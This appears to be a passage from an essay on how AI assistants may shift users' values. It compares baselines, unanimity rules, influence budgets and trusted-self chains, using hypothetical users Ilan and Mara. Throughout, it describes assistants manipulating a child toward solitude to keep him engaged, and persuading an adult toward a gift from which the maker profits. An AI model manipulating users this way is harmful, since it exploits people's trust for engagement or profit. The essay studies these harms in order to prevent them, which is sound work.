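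A snapshot from his first contact with AI, at age four, can't help us decide. He wanted to drive a digger, never go to bed and live with his parents forever. He had a temperament and some strong likes, but no view about how much company a good life needs, so his wish at 22 doesn't conflict with anything he valued then. A more careful interview wouldn't have helped, because he had no settled values yet. A later snapshot would include more of his values, but it would also be less independent of the assistant, which by the time he was 12 had been influencing him for eight years.

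### How early children now meet AI

Few children have used AI as early or as much as Ilan, but early use is no longer unusual. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that studies children's media use, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. More than a third of the nine-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Portfolio's *Már a 11 évesek több mint fele kipróbálta az AI-t* (2026) reports that 49% of those aged 9 to 12 had used AI in their free time and 10% did so every day, compared with 77% and 16% of those aged 13 to 17. The survey left out children under nine, but Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*,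 interviewed a Texan teenager whose six-year-old brother already talks to chatbots.

Asking an AI for advice probably affects a person's values more than asking it for facts. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* gives the main results as medians across countries: 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice about a worry or a decision, and 33% had used it as a companion or friend. Half of the daily users had used it for company. These figures are approximate because the samples in 14 of the countries were not random. In a separate survey of people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional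 Support, Survey Shows*, 2026).

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI daily vary widely. Common Sense Media reports 16%, excluding schoolwork. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports 36%. Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports 51%, but it covered only teenagers who used chatbots. In that survey, 46% of users said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a human.

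These surveys covered what young people do with AI, and in some cases how lonely or distressed they are, but not whether AI has changed what they value. So they show how many children an assistant could have influenced the way it may have influenced Ilan, but not how many it did.

### Three meanings of "uninfluenced"

The claim that Ilan has no uninfluenced baseline could mean three things, depending on what counts as uninfluenced. Someone's values at a given time are *AI-free* if no AI helped shape them. They are *independent* if the assistant under suspicion, its maker and anyone working with them had no part in shaping them. They are *unsteered* if no person or system shaped them in pursuit of an aim. A system trained to raise a score counts as pursuing an aim. The table applies these definitions to Mara, to Ilan and to a boy whose parents raised him in a strict sect without computers.

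| | Mara at 30 | Ilan at any age since four | The boy from the sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free | No, because of recommended videos | No | Yes |
| Independent of the assistant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unsteered | No | No | No |

A defence against manipulation by an assistant needs a baseline independent of that assistant, so a snapshot has to be taken before the influence it is meant to detect. The baseline may still reflect other influences, just as a company's auditors may have worked for other firms as long as they have no ties to the one they are auditing.

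This defence does not require an AI-free baseline, which may be no better than one shaped by AI, as the boy from the sect shows. Very few children will have one anyway. Portfolio reports that watching short videos was the most common daily habit in a Common Sense Media survey. Children who had watched any the day before typically spent 1 hour 19 minutes on them at ages 9 to 12, and 1 hour 55 minutes at ages 13 to 17. Recommender systems choose most of these videos, so a child who has never used a chatbot may still have spent years with AI. Requiring a baseline that nobody had steered would exclude everyone, because all parents and teachers have aims for the children they bring up.

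A record used to check an assistant only needs to be independent of that assistant, so Ilan would be better off if he had changed assistants. If he had switched to another company's product at 14, his diary from age 13 could serve as a check on the new assistant, though not on the old one. This works only if the two products are separate. If both companies had built on the same underlying model, or had trained their assistants to keep users talking, both assistants might have pushed him in the same direction, and comparing him before and after the switch would not reveal that influence.

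Ilan has used his assistant since he was four, so it has no independent state of him to consult. His other activities can't correct for its influence, because the limit of ν/(1 − ν) on how far a partly steered average can drift requires some evidence that the influence hasn't reached, and he has none. A designer who still wants a baseline has to find a substitute.

### What Ilan would have valued without the assistant

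The most obvious substitute for an uninfluenced baseline is the Ilan who would have grown up without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define a person's *natural reward evolution* as the probability distribution over the sequences of reward functions the person would have if the AI always did nothing. It is a distribution because Ilan could have turned out in several ways. Carroll and colleagues examine two objectives based on this distribution.

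Under the *natural shifts* objective, the AI scores each step t by

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Each self that Ilan might have become by that step scores what happens, and the assistant weights each score by the chance that he would have become that self. Suppose that without the assistant, he had a 60% chance of becoming solitary at 22 and a 40% chance of becoming sociable. The solitary Ilan gives 10 points to living alone and none to sharing a house, while the sociable Ilan gives 20 points to sharing and none to living alone. Living alone then scores 6 and sharing scores 8, so the assistant should encourage him to share a house. It should do this even though he would more likely have been solitary, and regardless of what the actual Ilan wants. If talking with the assistant has given him a wish to live on a houseboat, that wish counts only in proportion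 to the chance that he would have had it anyway.

This objective allows for growth, so it avoids the lock-in that a fixed snapshot can cause. But it can still lead an AI to push someone into a life he will hate. If the AI had left Derek alone, he would have gone on dreaming of being a poet. That hypothetical Derek rates poetry highly, so the AI still pushes the real Derek into it.

The *constrained real-time* objective prevents this. The AI scores each step by the person's actual values at that step, but it may use only policies that leave the whole distribution of reward functions exactly as it would have been without the AI. Making Derek hate poetry would break this rule, but so would almost anything else that matters to a growing child. Teaching a four-year-old to read, for example, leads him to want things he would not otherwise have wanted. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples,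 the only optimal policy under the constrained objective is to do nothing. An AI following either objective also gives up on helping someone develop better values than he would have developed alone.

Two earlier papers had tried related approaches. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), some of the same researchers trained a model on users' past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then penalised the recommender for moving users outside a region of "safe shifts", such as the changes users would have gone through without it. In simulations, this prevented manipulation while the recommender still held users' attention. Allowing a region around the baseline is more practical than demanding an exact match, but somebody has to decide its size.

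*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proposes that the designer mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that the AI should not use it as a means to an end. The AI then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that part. Suppose that keeping Ilan up late makes money for the assistant's maker in two ways. He uses the assistant for longer that night, and he gradually loses his taste for other people and uses it more in later years. If the designer marks his taste for company as delicate, the AI gets credit for the extra hours that night but not for the later ones, so it has no incentive to make him solitary. But it still gains from keeping him up, so it may slowly manipulate him into solitude by accident.

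All these proposals depend on a fact about what would have happened otherwise, and for Ilan it is unclear which alternative to imagine.

- The assistant might have stayed silent while everything else went on as before. He would then have been a child with a silent device, in a class where everyone else's talked.
- His parents might never have bought it. They would probably have bought a rival product or let him watch more videos.
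- Nobody might have invented AI. His parents might then have had different jobs and lived in another town, and he might never have met any of his friends.

These alternatives could produce three quite different young men, and the model provides no way to choose among them. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists, acknowledge that it is hard to define in practice, and suggest particular caution about influence where it is especially hard to define, as it surely is for a childhood.

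Even if we agreed on an alternative, we couldn't find out what Ilan would have been like in it. The best evidence would come from a trial in which researchers randomly gave some children an assistant and others none. Suppose that 30% of the first group wanted to live alone at 22, compared with 20% of the second. The assistant would then have caused the wish in at least a third of those in the first group who had it. But if it had also talked some naturally solitary children out of living alone, it could have caused more of these wishes, possibly all of them. So even from a perfect trial, Ilan could learn only that the chance that the assistant caused his wish is between 33% and 100%.

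It is also unclear why this other Ilan should have any authority. He never existed, so he made no promises or sacrifices and has no claim to obedience. His values are evidence of what the real Ilan would want if the assistant hadn't affected him, but they might be worse. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing course involves harm such as addiction or violence. If Ilan had grown up in a violent home and learned from the assistant that people can settle arguments without hitting each other, it would be absurd to steer him back towards the values he would otherwise have had.

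### A good human tutor as the standard

*Constructive Alignment* allows different baselines for different settings, and suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. Any teacher will influence a child, so by that standard what matters is whether the AI's influence differs from the kind we already accept. A tutor would also have taught Ilan to read, so teaching him to read doesn't count toward the limit on the assistant's influence.

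The paper's cap on total influence limits the sum over time of the distances between the person's expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline. Suppose someone measures the gap between an untutored Ilan and a tutored one on every birthday. A lasting one-point shift when he is four adds 18 points to the total by age 22, while the same shift at 20 adds only two. The cap therefore restricts influence most in early childhood. This seems right, since early influence lasts longest and a young child is least able to resist it.

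Comparing expected preferences can miss an assistant's influence. If an assistant was equally likely to make Ilan a recluse or a man who couldn't bear an evening alone, his expected preferences might match those of a boy whose tutor left him somewhere in between, and the measured influence would be zero. The constrained real-time objective would detect the difference because it compares whole distributions instead of averages.

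The comparison also depends on which tutor we imagine. A Jesuit, a communist and a cricket coach might each be good at the job, but the same child would turn out differently with each of them. Calling the tutor "good" adds a moral standard that someone has to defend. But researchers could compare the pupils of human tutors with children who use AI, and professions have long debated how a tutor should behave. People widely agree that a tutor should not ask a child to keep secrets from their parents, discourage other friendships, or accept pay that depends on how attached the child becomes.

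We can judge Ilan's assistant by this standard without knowing what he would have valued had he grown up without it. A good tutor who noticed that a 13-year-old talked to nobody else would have urged him to join a club and told his parents. If the logs show that the assistant instead suggested another game every evening at ten, it fell short of the standard. The comparison should cover the amount of contact as well as its content. A tutor who came for two hours a week might harmlessly use a style of conversation that, at five hours a day, would leave a child talking to nobody else.

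However, the standard applies to the assistant's conduct, not to how anyone should treat Ilan's wishes at 22. Proof that the assistant treated him badly would be a reason to question his wish to live alone, and perhaps to compensate him, but it would not show that he should share a house.

### The values of his parents' generation

Ilan's parents were adults before he met the assistant, so their values are easier to find out than those of a hypothetical Ilan. But they may disagree with each other and may have used the same assistant for the past eighteen years. More importantly, their values are not his. Parents have authority over a child partly because he can't yet run his own life, and that reason no longer applies once he grows up. If Ilan's father thinks a man should marry by 25, the assistant has no more reason to hold Ilan to that view than to a neighbour's.

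His parents are much more useful as witnesses. His mother may remember that at seven he brought friends home every day, and that he stopped about the time he began talking to the assistant in the evenings. This is evidence about his temperament that didn't come from the assistant, even though the assistant was already part of his life. She might be wrong about why he stopped, since his best friend could have moved away that year.

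Using an earlier generation's values as a fixed standard for everyone would have a much larger effect. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that early experiences shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If every assistant pulled its user towards the values of the last generation to reach adulthood before AI, assistants would block one of the main ways societies change. People born in 1900 would have chosen badly for those born in 1980, and there is no obvious reason to let people born in 1980 choose for everyone born later.

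Paul Christiano's post *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) provides a reason to accept some changes across generations more readily than others. Christiano distinguishes *deliberation*, which includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and talking with one another, from *competition*, which includes making money, fighting wars and running persuasive advertisements. He worries that competition favours whichever people and ideas are best at winning, whereas deliberation moves people towards who they want to be. On this view, parents who trust their children to think things through can accept that the children will reach different conclusions, as they did themselves. They have much less reason to accept a change caused by one product holding children's attention better than its rivals.

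The distinction is helpful but hard to apply to Ilan. He has thought seriously about solitude and can explain what he likes about it. He has also spent eighteen years with a product that may have beaten its rivals because lonely children stayed with it. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted lonely customers, since products that make children want to use them more tend to outsell those that don't. His opinions may therefore come from honest thinking about experiences that competition selected for him.

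### The first endorsed state of adulthood

The remaining substitute is a state that Ilan himself approves. At 18, he could spend some weeks without the assistant, with enough information, time and freedom from pressure for his approval to count. He could then record what he values. This record would be definite, and anyone he allowed could read it. It would also have more authority over him than the other substitutes, because he made it. If he asked a friend to hold him to part of it, he would be binding himself as Mara did at 33.

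The weakness of a record made at 18 is that the assistant would already have had fourteen years to influence him. Like Beth after the brainwashers' visit, he would be judging his values by standards that may have come from the same source as the values, but he couldn't find out what he was like beforehand, even from a full set of logs. The record would be a good check on later changes, but it couldn't show what went wrong before 18. If he already preferred the assistant's company when he made it, that preference would look like his starting point.

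Some weeks alone with his thoughts may therefore be less useful to Ilan than some months among people who live differently. Mara can reflect on her wish by remembering how she lived before the assistant, but Ilan would have to try another way of living for the first time. He might share a house for a summer, work somewhere that doesn't allow phones, or try an assistant from another company. If he still wants to live alone afterwards, his wish will rest on a comparison he made himself. But someone who has rarely shared a kitchen will find it tiring at first, and Ilan might go home before he knows whether he could have enjoyed it.

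The age at which someone makes the record also matters. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, and that people continue to change systematically in adulthood. A record made at 18 could therefore go out of date quickly and should not set an assistant's goals. Ilan could make a provisional record at 18 and another at 25, and have the assistant use both as alarms.

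### Whether anybody ever had a baseline

Ilan could object to this whole search on the grounds that his parents had no uninfluenced baseline either, and nobody proposes to question their wishes.

1. Other people shape everyone's values before they are old enough to judge them.
2. We still treat adults' values as their own and let them run their own lives.
3. So the lack of an uninfluenced baseline doesn't take away a person's authority over his own life.
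4. Ilan's upbringing differs from other people's only in that some of the influence came from AI.
5. So his values have the same standing as anyone else's.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses the puzzle behind the first two steps. If an adult is to determine his own life, he needs a self that can do the determining. To have chosen that self, he would have needed an earlier self, which he would also have had to choose, and so on. It seems to follow that nobody is ever self-determined. Feinberg answers that self-creation is a matter of degree and starts very early. A small child already has inclinations, and his parents respond to them. The slightly more developed child who results contributes a little more to the next stage. There is no moment when outside influence stops and the person takes over, but by adulthood he has done much of the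 shaping himself.

On this account, Ilan's childhood should be judged by how much he contributed to it. A personal assistant does well by this standard in one respect. When Ilan was six and asked for stories about trains, his assistant told him some, whereas a teacher with thirty pupils would have told them all the same story. But a recommender also responds closely to a child's inclinations, because doing so holds his attention. Feinberg's answer works best if those around the child use what they learn about him for his own good. If a system detects that a boy is shy and uses this to keep him at home, his shyness has helped shape the result, but it would be odd to say that he created himself.

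Feinberg also explains that some rights are held in trust for a child until he can exercise them, and that someone can violate them before then. A baby can't use his right to walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate it in advance. Similarly, an assistant could violate Ilan's right to choose his own friends long before he was old enough to exercise it, by leaving him unable to make any. People can protect this right without knowing what he will want or would have wanted, by keeping important options open until he can choose among them.

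*Constructive Alignment* includes a similar idea in its proposal on *empowerment*. When an AI is uncertain about what someone wants, it should favour actions that preserve or expand what the person can do later, including their ability to form new beliefs and preferences. This constraint should be strongest for a four-year-old like Ilan, whose wants are as uncertain as anyone's. An assistant can't keep every option open for him, since a child who practises the violin for three hours a day has less time for football, and a child who never commits to anything misses what only commitment can teach. But it can protect his ability to get along with other people without deciding what sort of life he should have, because few lives go well without that ability.

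### Scale, aim and uniformity

The fourth step in Ilan's argument is the most vulnerable, because a critic could reply that AI's influence differs from that of parents, schools and friends in scale, aims and uniformity. But when the boy from the sect turns 18, the law lets him run his own life, even though his parents gave him a very narrow upbringing. Others may offer him help and information, but they may not overrule him. So even if growing up with AI was as bad as growing up in a sect, that wouldn't justify taking decisions away from Ilan at 22. It could only justify asking him more questions and protecting younger children better.

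*Scale* does not yet generally distinguish AI from earlier influences. Most of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey did not use AI every day in their free time. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that about 93% of the young people in the Gallup study had at least one strong in-person friendship. For most of them, AI is one influence among several. For Ilan and others who use it for hours a day, AI may be a larger influence than any single teacher or friend has ever been, and no parent is available at every hour for eighteen years, as an assistant could be. This supports making the rules depend on how much someone uses an assistant. *Constructive Alignment* likewise argues that requirements should increase with a system's influence.

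Other influences on children have aims too, just as AI does. Schools deliberately teach tolerance and self-control, churches teach faith, and toy companies have advertised to children for decades. A loving parent's aims, however, include the child's own good, and the parent suffers if the child turns out unhappy. A company paid by subscription may profit from an unhappy customer who stays. But companies differ, and some parents mainly want an heir for the family firm. An AI's aims may even be easier to check than a parent's, if its developer publishes its instructions and lets outsiders test whether it follows them. How much an AI differs from a loving parent in this respect therefore depends on how its developer makes money and on who can inspect the system.

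*Uniformity* is the strongest of the three. Parents make different mistakes, and across a population these largely cancel out. If a million pairs of parents each pushed their child one point up or down some scale of values, independently and with equal odds, the average would typically shift by about a thousandth of a point. If one assistant pushed a million children one point in the same direction, the average would shift by the full point. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies in which recommenders made people's choices more alike, and in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it less varied across the group. These studies measured behaviour and creative work, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

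If an assistant tended to treat all children in a similar way, the effect would be hard to notice because a child would have no unaffected peers to compare himself with. If Ilan alone had grown up with the assistant, he could see from his old classmates that most people his age don't find company so tiring. But if they had all used it, his wish to live alone would look normal to everyone, including any researcher who used their average as a baseline. National curricula and state broadcasters have also had uniform effects, and personalised assistants might treat each child differently.

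This is a reason to want several assistants, made by companies with different interests, and some children who use none. It is also a reason to collect independent evidence about children as they grow up. Ilan's school could have asked him every two years to write a letter about what he cared about and whom he liked spending time with, and kept the letters where the assistant couldn't read them. The assistant would still have influenced what he wrote. But a letter at eight about his three best friends, followed by one at fourteen that mentioned nobody, would have given someone a reason to ask him, while he was still a child, what had happened.

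## Using several past selves together

An assistant could learn little about how Ilan should live at 22 from a letter he wrote at eight, but the letter would be useful alongside a later one and his own account of what changed. The fixed snapshot, the rolling window and the last endorsed state might also work better together, because they fail in different ways. The snapshot goes out of date, the window can be shifted by slow manipulation, and a person can endorse a state after somebody has already influenced her reflection. A designer could require a person's selves to agree, limit how much the assistant may change her, let each self choose its successor, or use each self for a different purpose.

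### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person scores it at least as high as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by the standards of the person in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Θ contains every state the person could reach, including ones she has never been in. If several policies pass, the full rule, *ParetoUD*, picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another.

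This rule never adds one self's points to another's, so a self can't gain power by scoring everything more generously. It also rules out most ways of changing people against their will. The table shows how the two Bobs would score three steps, depending on how many of the steps include conspiracy videos.

| Steps with videos | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −300 |
| One | −80 | −100 |
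| Two | −190 | 100 |
| Three | −300 | 300 |

Each video lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points compared with inaction, so he objects even to one. Showing a video with only a small probability doesn't help, because his expected score still falls. Only inaction passes, although influenced Bob rates it worst of all. The result is the same if someone else has already converted him, since natural Bob is still a state he could return to.

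The protection depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing meant leaving a recommender's present settings alone, and those settings already showed Bob the videos at every step, influenced Bob would lose 200 points for each video the AI removed. Under unanimity, the AI then couldn't remove any of them. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

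In the other examples, unanimity protects Derek from a life as a poet, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, because tired Diana objects. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But the rule doesn't determine which, so an AI whose maker ran a cookery school could push Taylor towards cooking without breaking it.

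The rule even allows the AI to frighten Charlie into drinking more water. All the Charlies, including the anxious ones, prefer two units of water to one, and none of them rates the act of making him anxious. A person's selves can agree on an outcome without accepting how the AI brought it about.

For Mara, the main difficulty is the size of Θ. An assistant that could talk her into almost anything could turn her into someone who objected to almost anything. Each of these possible Maras has a veto, so a more persuasive assistant is allowed to do less. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar criticism, arguing that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if nothing passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

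A designer could count only the selves on record. The assistant could then move Mara's savings to an account with lower fees, which every recorded Mara would welcome, but it couldn't help her give the savings to the cause. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar test, which Pettigrew proposed for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own later judgement. Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and asked for her agreement both before and after the nudge. This test works well for changes the assistant proposes but poorly for something Mara asks for, because it lets the woman of 30 block her request for the rest of her life.

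Weighing the selves would be less rigid. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) discusses an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the assistant checks how often each friend has had a preferred meal, and it multiplies the results as though each friend at each check were a separate person. Multiplying prevents the assistant from ignoring anyone, since a single zero makes the product zero.

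This method would produce compromises if it were applied to one person's selves. If one Mara wants everything to go to the children, another wants everything to go to the cause, and each scores a division by her side's share, an equal split gives the highest product. But if the assistant counts one Mara for each year, and two favour the children while eight favour the cause, the children's share falls to 20%. A manipulator would therefore gain by converting her early, because each additional year would add another self who favours the cause.

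### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* restricts the assistant's influence directly. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step *t* between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. The paper's two limits are then:

- Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step;
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, where B is the *influence budget*.

The paper calls δ_max a limit on the speed of change, but its formula is stricter and limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly she got there. A speed limit would restrict only how much Δ grows from one step to the next. Suppose the assistant caused all of Mara's forty changes, one every three months. A speed limit of one change per quarter would never stop it, and at the same pace she would be eighty changes from the baseline by age 50. With δ_max set at five changes, the assistant would have to stop moving her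 further from the baseline when she was 31¼.

As in Ilan's childhood, the earlier a lasting change comes, the more of the budget it uses. The table assumes that someone measures the gap on each birthday from 31 to 40.

| When the assistant causes the forty changes | Gap at 40 | Total counted against B |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | 40 | 400 |
| Four a year | 40 | 220 |
| All in the last year | 40 | 40 |

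A manipulator who needs only one signature, at 40, would wait until the last year to act. The budget is least effective against this strategy, so it must be used with δ_max.

The budget mainly hurts people who are growing. Suppose Mara, at 30, asks the assistant to help her worry less about money. It succeeds before her next birthday, and she stays calmer for good. If this counts as one change, it uses one point of the budget on every birthday, or ten by the time she is 40. With a budget of ten for those years, the assistant couldn't cause any other lasting change. If the same ten points had to cover her forties too, it could stay within the limit only by making her anxious again. An AI that planned ahead would refuse to help her.

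Counting only new movement would avoid this. Her calm would then count for one point, once, and the forty changes would count for forty on any schedule. A designer could also set a separate budget for each of the four layers of preference that *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. An assistant might have a large budget for changing Mara's taste in food and a very small one for changing what she thinks she owes her family. The limits should also apply to all her AI products combined, because ten assistants that each stay within budget could together move her ten times as far as one could.

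The great advantage of a budget over the other arrangements is that changes from friends and books don't count against it, so the assistant can help Mara give to the cause if those are what changed her. But separating those changes from the assistant's influence again depends on a baseline that nobody can observe. The budget also limits only what the assistant does to her. If the assistant has already exceeded it, the budget provides no way to decide whether to carry out the resulting wish.

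### A chain of trusted selves

The third arrangement lets each self decide which later self to trust. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows. An appendix outlines a rough, step-by-step proposal for using honest answers to direct a very capable AI, given that nobody today can judge what the distant future should look like.

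1. The AI considers many possible futures. With its help, the person picks whoever in them he would most trust to decide for him, usually himself a day later. Call this delegate H₁.
2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick, which gives H₂, and continues in the same way.
3. After many rounds, the AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

For each choice, the person only has to judge whether he would rather hand over to a self who has eaten and slept than to one who hasn't. He doesn't have to know what is best for the next century. He may also choose somebody wiser than himself, or a machine.

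Mara could do something similar by writing down, once a year, what kind of Mara should take over from her. At 30 she might trust a successor who had kept up with her friends and had taken financial advice from more than one source. This is a stronger check than the last endorsed state, in which the later Mara approves her own values, because the earlier Mara sets the terms. But each year's Mara writes the terms for the next. If the assistant wins her over at 34, in a way that the Mara of 33 wouldn't have noticed, its influence will affect the terms she writes for 35 and those for every year after. The Maras up to 33 remain sound, so an investigator who found the problem could go back to the Mara of 33. Mara would then have to re-examine everything she had approved since, including what she had learned from honest sources.

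Shorter steps make each judgement easier but add links to the chain. Suppose a ten-year chain has yearly links, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. All ten links would be sound 82% of the time. If the links were daily, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, all 3,650 would be sound less than 3% of the time. The daily chain would need an error rate of about 1 in 18,000 per link to be as safe as the yearly one.

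Christiano, Cotra and Xu accept that small errors could send the process "off the rails", but reply that people already depend on the same "bucket brigade", since everyone's daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow. This is a good answer for ordinary mistakes, which push people in different directions and which friends often help to correct. It is less reassuring if one assistant pushes the same way at every step.

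One defence against subtle manipulation assumes that it rarely happens unless somebody aims for it. In one example, a man watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later he decides to devote himself to making paperclips, and nothing in his thinking looks wrong. But he could have watched many other advertisements, and beforehand he wouldn't have cared which. Nearly all the men he might have become think that a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI can therefore give more weight to what most of these possible selves conclude, without knowing how the advertisement worked or even that it was manipulative.

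If Mara at 30 was indifferent between twenty assistants, and nineteen would have left her wanting to provide for the children but the twentieth would not, there is reason to suspect the twentieth. Comparing these outcomes is more informative than comparing her with her younger self, because it accounts for changes that would have happened with any of the assistants. But it requires the AI to answer difficult questions about lives she never lived, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu are unsure that it could.

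An unusual self may also be the one who got things right. In their example, people think clearly only in a certain kind of air, so most possible atmospheres would slowly drive them mad, and the average self would be a poor guide. Their proposal therefore makes the average a default that other evidence can override, such as evidence that one set of conditions is closest to what people are adapted to. Mara might likewise have met an exceptionally wise friend in only one of twenty possible lives. Averaging would discount that friend's influence as heavily as the assistant's.

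### Different selves for different decisions

The fourth arrangement is a new combination of the parts already discussed, and nobody has tested it. It assigns a reference point to each kind of decision according to the stakes and whether Mara could undo the decision. The nearest precedent is the principle in *Constructive Alignment* that requirements should grow with a system's influence. But the stakes can be high even when the system has little influence. A transfer of all her savings is serious even if the assistant never mentioned the cause.

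| Matter | Reference point | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Daily requests, such as groceries or the tone of an email | Rolling window of a few months | Fills in what she hasn't specified and otherwise does as she asks |
| Larger decisions she can undo, such as a monthly donation | Last endorsed state | Points out any conflict, then does as she asks |
| Large decisions she can't undo, such as giving away her savings | Last endorsed state | Waits three months, tells a named friend, then does as she asks if she still wants it |
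| Her overall change since 30 | Fixed snapshot | Arranges a review, whose outcome the snapshot doesn't restrict |

The window controls only small matters, so it can drift a long way without doing much harm. Even a badly outdated snapshot won't bind Mara to her old choices, because it only starts a conversation. To avoid constant alarms, the snapshot could trigger a review after every ten changes, which at her usual pace would mean reviews at 32½, 35, 37½ and 40. Each review should show her everything that has changed since she was 30, not just the last ten changes. Otherwise a manipulator could treat each review as a fresh start.

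The categories need careful definition. Forty gifts of 2.5% would each look like a small matter, so the assistant has to add up gifts to the same or connected recipients and compare the total with the threshold. Some decisions also become irreversible later. Mara can rewrite her will only until she dies, so a large change to it deserves a review even though she could still undo it.

During the three months, the assistant and its maker should not bring up the cause, or the delay will give them more time to persuade her. A pause should work well against one evening of persuasion. It will do little by itself against ten years of influence, but it means her friend hears about the plan before she gives the money. Waiting can also do harm, for example if a charity needs money during a famine, so the friend should be able to shorten the delay.

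### Two versions of Mara, and Ilan

The next table applies all four arrangements to Mara's wish to give her savings to the cause and to Ilan's wishes to live alone and to spend his inheritance on a lifetime subscription. Unanimity here counts only the selves on record, and the chain does not average over possible selves.

| Arrangement | Mara, changed by the assistant | Mara, changed by friends and books | Ilan |
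|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Refuses to help with the gift | Refuses to help with the gift | Helps with both if his adult selves agree |
| Influence budget, with δ_max at five changes | Should have stopped moving her at 31¼; gives no ruling on the gift | Helps with the gift | Can't measure the influence without choosing a baseline, such as a good tutor |
| Chain of trust | Probably approves the gift, since each yearly step is small | Probably approves the gift | Starts from a self the assistant had already influenced |
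| Division of labour | Reviews from 32½; a three-month wait; then helps if she still wants it | The same | Helps him find a flat; waits before buying the subscription |

Only the budget treats the two Maras differently, and only if somebody can work out what caused her changes. The division of labour puts both through the same procedure, which burdens the Mara who listened to her friends. But she loses three months and a few evenings, whereas under unanimity she would permanently lose the assistant's help. The other Mara gets several chances to see how much she has changed and who changed her, though she may still give the money away.

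The division of labour helps Ilan because it treats his two wishes differently. The assistant has little reason to delay his move to a flat, since he can leave if he is lonely, but he may never get his inheritance back. A seller with so much influence over a buyer should not complete the sale alone with him, whatever he wanted at 18.

### Whether the checks are paternalistic

Mara could object that she is 40, sane and spending her own money, and that her brother-in-law doesn't have to explain himself when he buys a boat. Paternalism usually means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. By that definition, refusing to move her savings is plainly paternalistic. Delaying the move for three months is also paternalistic, though less so, and even asking her a question can be if she has asked the assistant to stop.

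One reply is that Mara agreed to the checks in advance, as people do with self-binding directives. This helps only if she really chose them. A default she accepted at 30, when Ilan was four, along with twenty pages of terms is weak evidence of consent. It would be better to offer the checks clearly, ask about them again at each review, and let people decline. If Mara wants to switch them off, the change could take effect after the same three-month wait, so that nobody who wanted her signature could get the protection removed that same evening.

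Another reply is that leaving the checks out isn't neutral, because the assistant will influence Mara anyway. Carroll and colleagues argue that ignoring the problem of preference change doesn't solve it. They are right, but their point supports restricting the assistant more directly than it supports questioning Mara. If the assistant's maker may profit from her change of mind, the first remedy should be to prevent that profit, or at least to make the maker disclose its interest. Designers should use checks on Mara only for what those restrictions miss.

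The objection is most serious for people who change a lot for good reasons. A woman leaving a controlling husband or a strict church may differ sharply from every earlier self on record. An assistant that kept reminding her how devoted she used to be would help the husband or the church control her. Even a delay could be dangerous if she needed money to leave. Safety should override the waiting period, and she should be able to tell the assistant not to mention parts of her past.

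These arguments allow questions and short delays before large, irreversible acts, but they don't allow a past self to block those acts indefinitely. If Mara has seen the record, waited three months and talked to her friend, and still wants to give to the cause, the assistant should help her. Some manipulated people will lose their savings under this rule. The alternative is to let somebody else decide when an adult's considered wishes stop counting, and it would be dangerous for a company or a government to have that power.

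### Who keeps the records and who hears an appeal

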